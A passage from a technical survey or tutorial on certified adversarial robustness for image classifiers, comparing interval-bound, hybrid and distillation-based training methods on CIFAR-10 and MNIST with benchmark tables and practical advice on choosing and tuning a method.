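Published comparisons of these methods often used different verifiers, time limits and amounts of tuning. Mao and colleagues trained them all in one code library on CNN7, a seven-layer convolutional network with over ten million parameters, and tuned each method separately. The verifier had up to 1,000 seconds per image. The CIFAR-10 results, in percent, were:

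| Training | Unperturbed, 2/255 | Under attack, 2/255 | Verified, 2/255 | Unperturbed, 8/255 | Under attack, 8/255 | Verified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 88.67 | 72.41 | ≈0 | 78.71 | 35.93 | ≈0 |
| Interval bounds | 67.49 | 56.10 | 55.99 | 48.51 | 35.48 | 35.28 |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60 | 57.28 | 57.11 | 48.25 | 32.77 | 32.59 |
| TAPS | 74.44 | 62.62 | 61.27 | 49.96 | 35.69 | 35.25 |
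| SABR | 77.86 | 65.56 | 63.61 | 52.71 | 36.11 | 35.34 |
| TAPS with SABR's small box | 77.05 | 66.09 | 64.21 | 51.49 | 35.54 | 35.11 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 | 67.69 | 64.41 | 54.28 | 36.02 | 35.41 |

The zeros for PGD training come from only ten images, so on their own they are compatible with a verified accuracy of up to about 26%. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, found similar results in a larger test. Branch and bound, run for up to 600 seconds on each of 500 images, verified 1.2% at 2/255 and none at 8/255 for PGD-trained networks of the same architecture. Han and Kim's much smaller PGD-trained network reached 36.70% at 2/255, so the near-zero result depends on the network's size. The near-zero result also contradicts Deshmukh and colleagues' recommendation of PGD training over interval bounds for complex datasets, at least for a network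 this large.

At 2/255, SABR, MTL-IBP and TAPS with the small box improve on interval-bound training by about eight points in verified accuracy and 10 to 11 points in accuracy on unperturbed images. Plain TAPS improves on it by about five and seven points, respectively. The order of the best three is uncertain. Over three random seeds, verified accuracy averaged 64.00% for MTL-IBP, 63.96% for TAPS with the small box and 63.62% for SABR, with standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.4 points.

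At 8/255, the hybrids do not verify more images than interval-bound training does by a margin larger than chance could explain. They do raise accuracy on unperturbed images, by almost six points for MTL-IBP, but the networks still misclassify nearly half of these images, which limits their use.

The PGD row understates how well adversarial training works at 8/255. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) trained the same architecture against PGD for 30 epochs instead of 240, and accuracy under AutoAttack was 42.55% instead of 35.93%. Robust overfitting during the longer run probably explains the difference. Much larger networks trained with generated data now reach about 75%, more than twice the best verified accuracy in the table.

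Mao and colleagues also estimated the share of unstable units at 2/255. They sampled 50 noisy copies of each image to get a lower limit and used interval bounds to get an upper one:

| Training | Unstable units, lower limit | Unstable units, upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 0.97% | 1.26% |
| CROWN-IBP | 1.16% | 1.69% |
| TAPS | 1.00% | 1.68% |
| SABR | 1.37% | 2.82% |
| TAPS with small box | 1.32% | 2.64% |
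| MTL-IBP | 1.53% | 3.42% |

The methods that leave more units unstable tend to verify more images, as long as the unstable share stays within a few percent. In the same kind of sampling on MNIST, adversarial training also left far fewer unstable units than standard training, but more than certified training. At a radius of 0.1, the network trained with interval bounds had about a third as many unstable units as one trained with EDAC, a stronger variant of PGD training.

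The better networks take longer to verify. On one GPU, MTL-IBP took 10 hours to train at 2/255, and verifying the 10,000 test images took 75 hours. Verifying the interval-bound network took 36 hours.

Changing the verifier would probably make little difference. Mao and colleagues found that two branch-and-bound programs disagreed on only 15 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images at a perturbation radius of 2/255. The difficulty lies largely in the images themselves. For 2,350 of the images, no certified network in the benchmark was provably robust. If the networks had failed independently of one another, there would have been about 35 such images.

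The gap is narrower at smaller radii and on simpler data. On MNIST at radius 0.1, TAPS reached 99.16% accuracy on unperturbed images and 98.52% verified accuracy, close to the 98.97% that PGD training reached under attack. At 0.3, TAPS reached 93.95% verified accuracy and plain interval-bound training reached 93.80%. Xiao and colleagues' best verified accuracies with the ReLU stability loss were 95.60% at 0.1 and 80.68% at 0.3, though they used smaller networks and an older verifier.

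### Learning from an adversarially trained teacher

An adversarially trained network can help train another network even when a verifier proves almost nothing about the first. In knowledge distillation, one network (the teacher) supplies training targets for another (the student). De Palma trained a teacher against PGD, then used it to guide a student with the same architecture, whose loss included interval bounds.

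His method, CC-Dist, adds a term to the CC-IBP loss that compares the student's features with the teacher's, where features are the activations just before the last layer. For each feature, it mixes the student's value at the attacked image with its interval bounds, using the same weight $\alpha$, to get a lower and an upper value. The added term is the squared distance from the teacher's feature to whichever value is farther. The student thus has to match the teacher's features and keep its bounds narrow.

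Over six runs on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255, CC-Dist raised accuracy on unperturbed images from 79.83% to 81.59% and verified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%. At 8/255, accuracy on unperturbed images rose by a point, but verified accuracy barely changed. The method also helped at 1/255 on ImageNet images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, though verified accuracy was still only 14.12%.

Melis and colleagues use the teacher's class probabilities instead of its features. Their loss, AD-CERT, is

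$$L = (1-\alpha)\, \mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{teacher}}(x) \,\|\, P_{\text{student}}(x_{\text{adv}})\big) + \alpha\, L_{\text{IBP}}$$

The student receives the attacked image and is trained to reproduce the probabilities the teacher gives for the original. Suppose the teacher gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The student matches them with a margin of $\ln 9$, or about 2.2, and a larger margin would raise the loss. With an ordinary label, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows without limit. Melis and colleagues suggest that a finite target makes training smoother.

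The attack is essential to the transfer from teacher to student. Without the interval term, a student trained to match the teacher only on unperturbed images had 30.72% accuracy under AutoAttack at 2/255, compared with 72.41% for the teacher. A student trained to match the teacher on attacked images reached 73.62%.

AD-CERT reached verified accuracies of 65.08% at 2/255 and 35.84% at 8/255, with accuracies of 79.21% and 53.69% on unperturbed images. Melis and colleagues report an advantage of up to 5.40 points over CC-Dist, but that figure depends on their own rerun of CC-Dist, which reached a verified accuracy of only 59.80% at 2/255. De Palma reported an average of 64.43% for CC-Dist at the same radius. Compared with De Palma's results, AD-CERT's verified accuracy is 0.65 points higher, but its accuracy on unperturbed images is more than two points lower.

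The rerun network was about as robust as De Palma's, with 69.97% accuracy under AutoAttack compared with 70.62%, so most of the shortfall came from inputs on which robustness was not proved. The rerun used AD-CERT's settings and a different teacher, and Melis and colleagues acknowledge that further tuning could narrow the gap. Until someone tunes both methods equally, neither has a clear lead at 2/255.

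### Networks that will be compressed

Many devices can't store or run a full-size network. Pruning removes weights, and quantisation stores the remaining numbers with fewer bits. Either one changes the network's scores, so a proof about the original doesn't cover the compressed version.

CACTUS, the method in *Compression Aware Certified Training* (Xu and Singh, 2025), trains a network together with compressed versions of itself. For every batch, it builds a small set of networks from the current weights, such as the full network and a copy without 70% of its weights. It computes an ordinary loss and a SABR loss on each network, averages the results, and updates the shared weights. The pruned copies leave out the weights with the smallest magnitude, so they change during training as different weights become the smallest.

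Rounding has no useful gradient, so training for quantisation needs a substitute for it. If the allowed values are a distance $q$ apart, rounding moves each weight by at most $q/2$. CACTUS therefore searches for a small change to the weights that raises the loss, and trains the network to withstand it. Like PGD on images, this search can miss the worst case.

Xu and Singh report better standard and certified accuracy than existing methods under most of the conditions they tested. Training takes longer with each version added to the set, and the deployed version still needs its own verification. The weight search in particular gives no guarantee about the quantised network.

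### Choosing a training method

The choice depends mainly on whether proofs are needed, and then on the radius. The figures below are for CIFAR-10 unless the row lists another dataset.

| Need | Training to try first | Accuracy to expect | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance to known attacks, no proofs | PGD or TRADES, a large network and generated data | About 75% under AutoAttack at 8/255 | Almost no proofs; an unknown attack may do better |
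| Proofs for a small network trained against PGD | Verify at a radius below the training radius; then add an $\ell_1$ penalty, a stability loss or grafting | About 52% verified at 2/255 with grafting | Large networks and large radii |
| Proofs on simple images such as MNIST | Interval bounds or a hybrid | About 98% verified at 0.1 and 94% at 0.3 | Photographs, where the accuracy cost is much higher |
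| Proofs on photographs at about 2/255 | MTL-IBP or SABR with little weight on the bounds; distillation if a robust teacher is available | 64–65% verified, about 80% on unperturbed images | Days of verification; cheap verifiers prove little |
| Proofs on photographs at 8/255 | MTL-IBP with a weight near 0.5, or a 1-Lipschitz network | 35–40% verified, about 54% on unperturbed images | Nearly half of ordinary images are misclassified |
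| Fast proofs for many images | Interval bounds | 54% verified at 2/255 with interval arithmetic alone | Low accuracy on unperturbed images |

A 1-Lipschitz network limits by design how much its output can change when the input changes. SortNet, a network of this type that uses no ReLUs, had a verified accuracy of 40.39% at 8/255, according to the results Melis and colleagues collected. At 2/255 its verified accuracy was 56.94%, well below the hybrids.

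Network size limits proofs less after certified training than after adversarial training. Certified training can use a network with ten million parameters because it keeps almost all units stable, though no method here comes close to proving useful robustness on full-size ImageNet photographs.

The weight on the bounds is the first setting to tune in a hybrid. The trial runs described for the stability loss also work here, and timeouts are again a reason to raise the weight. If verified accuracy almost equals accuracy under attack and both are low, the bounds are restricting the network too much, and a lower weight may improve both. If the verifier still times out at a weight that already lowers accuracy on unperturbed images, the alternatives are to use a smaller network or accept proofs at a smaller radius.
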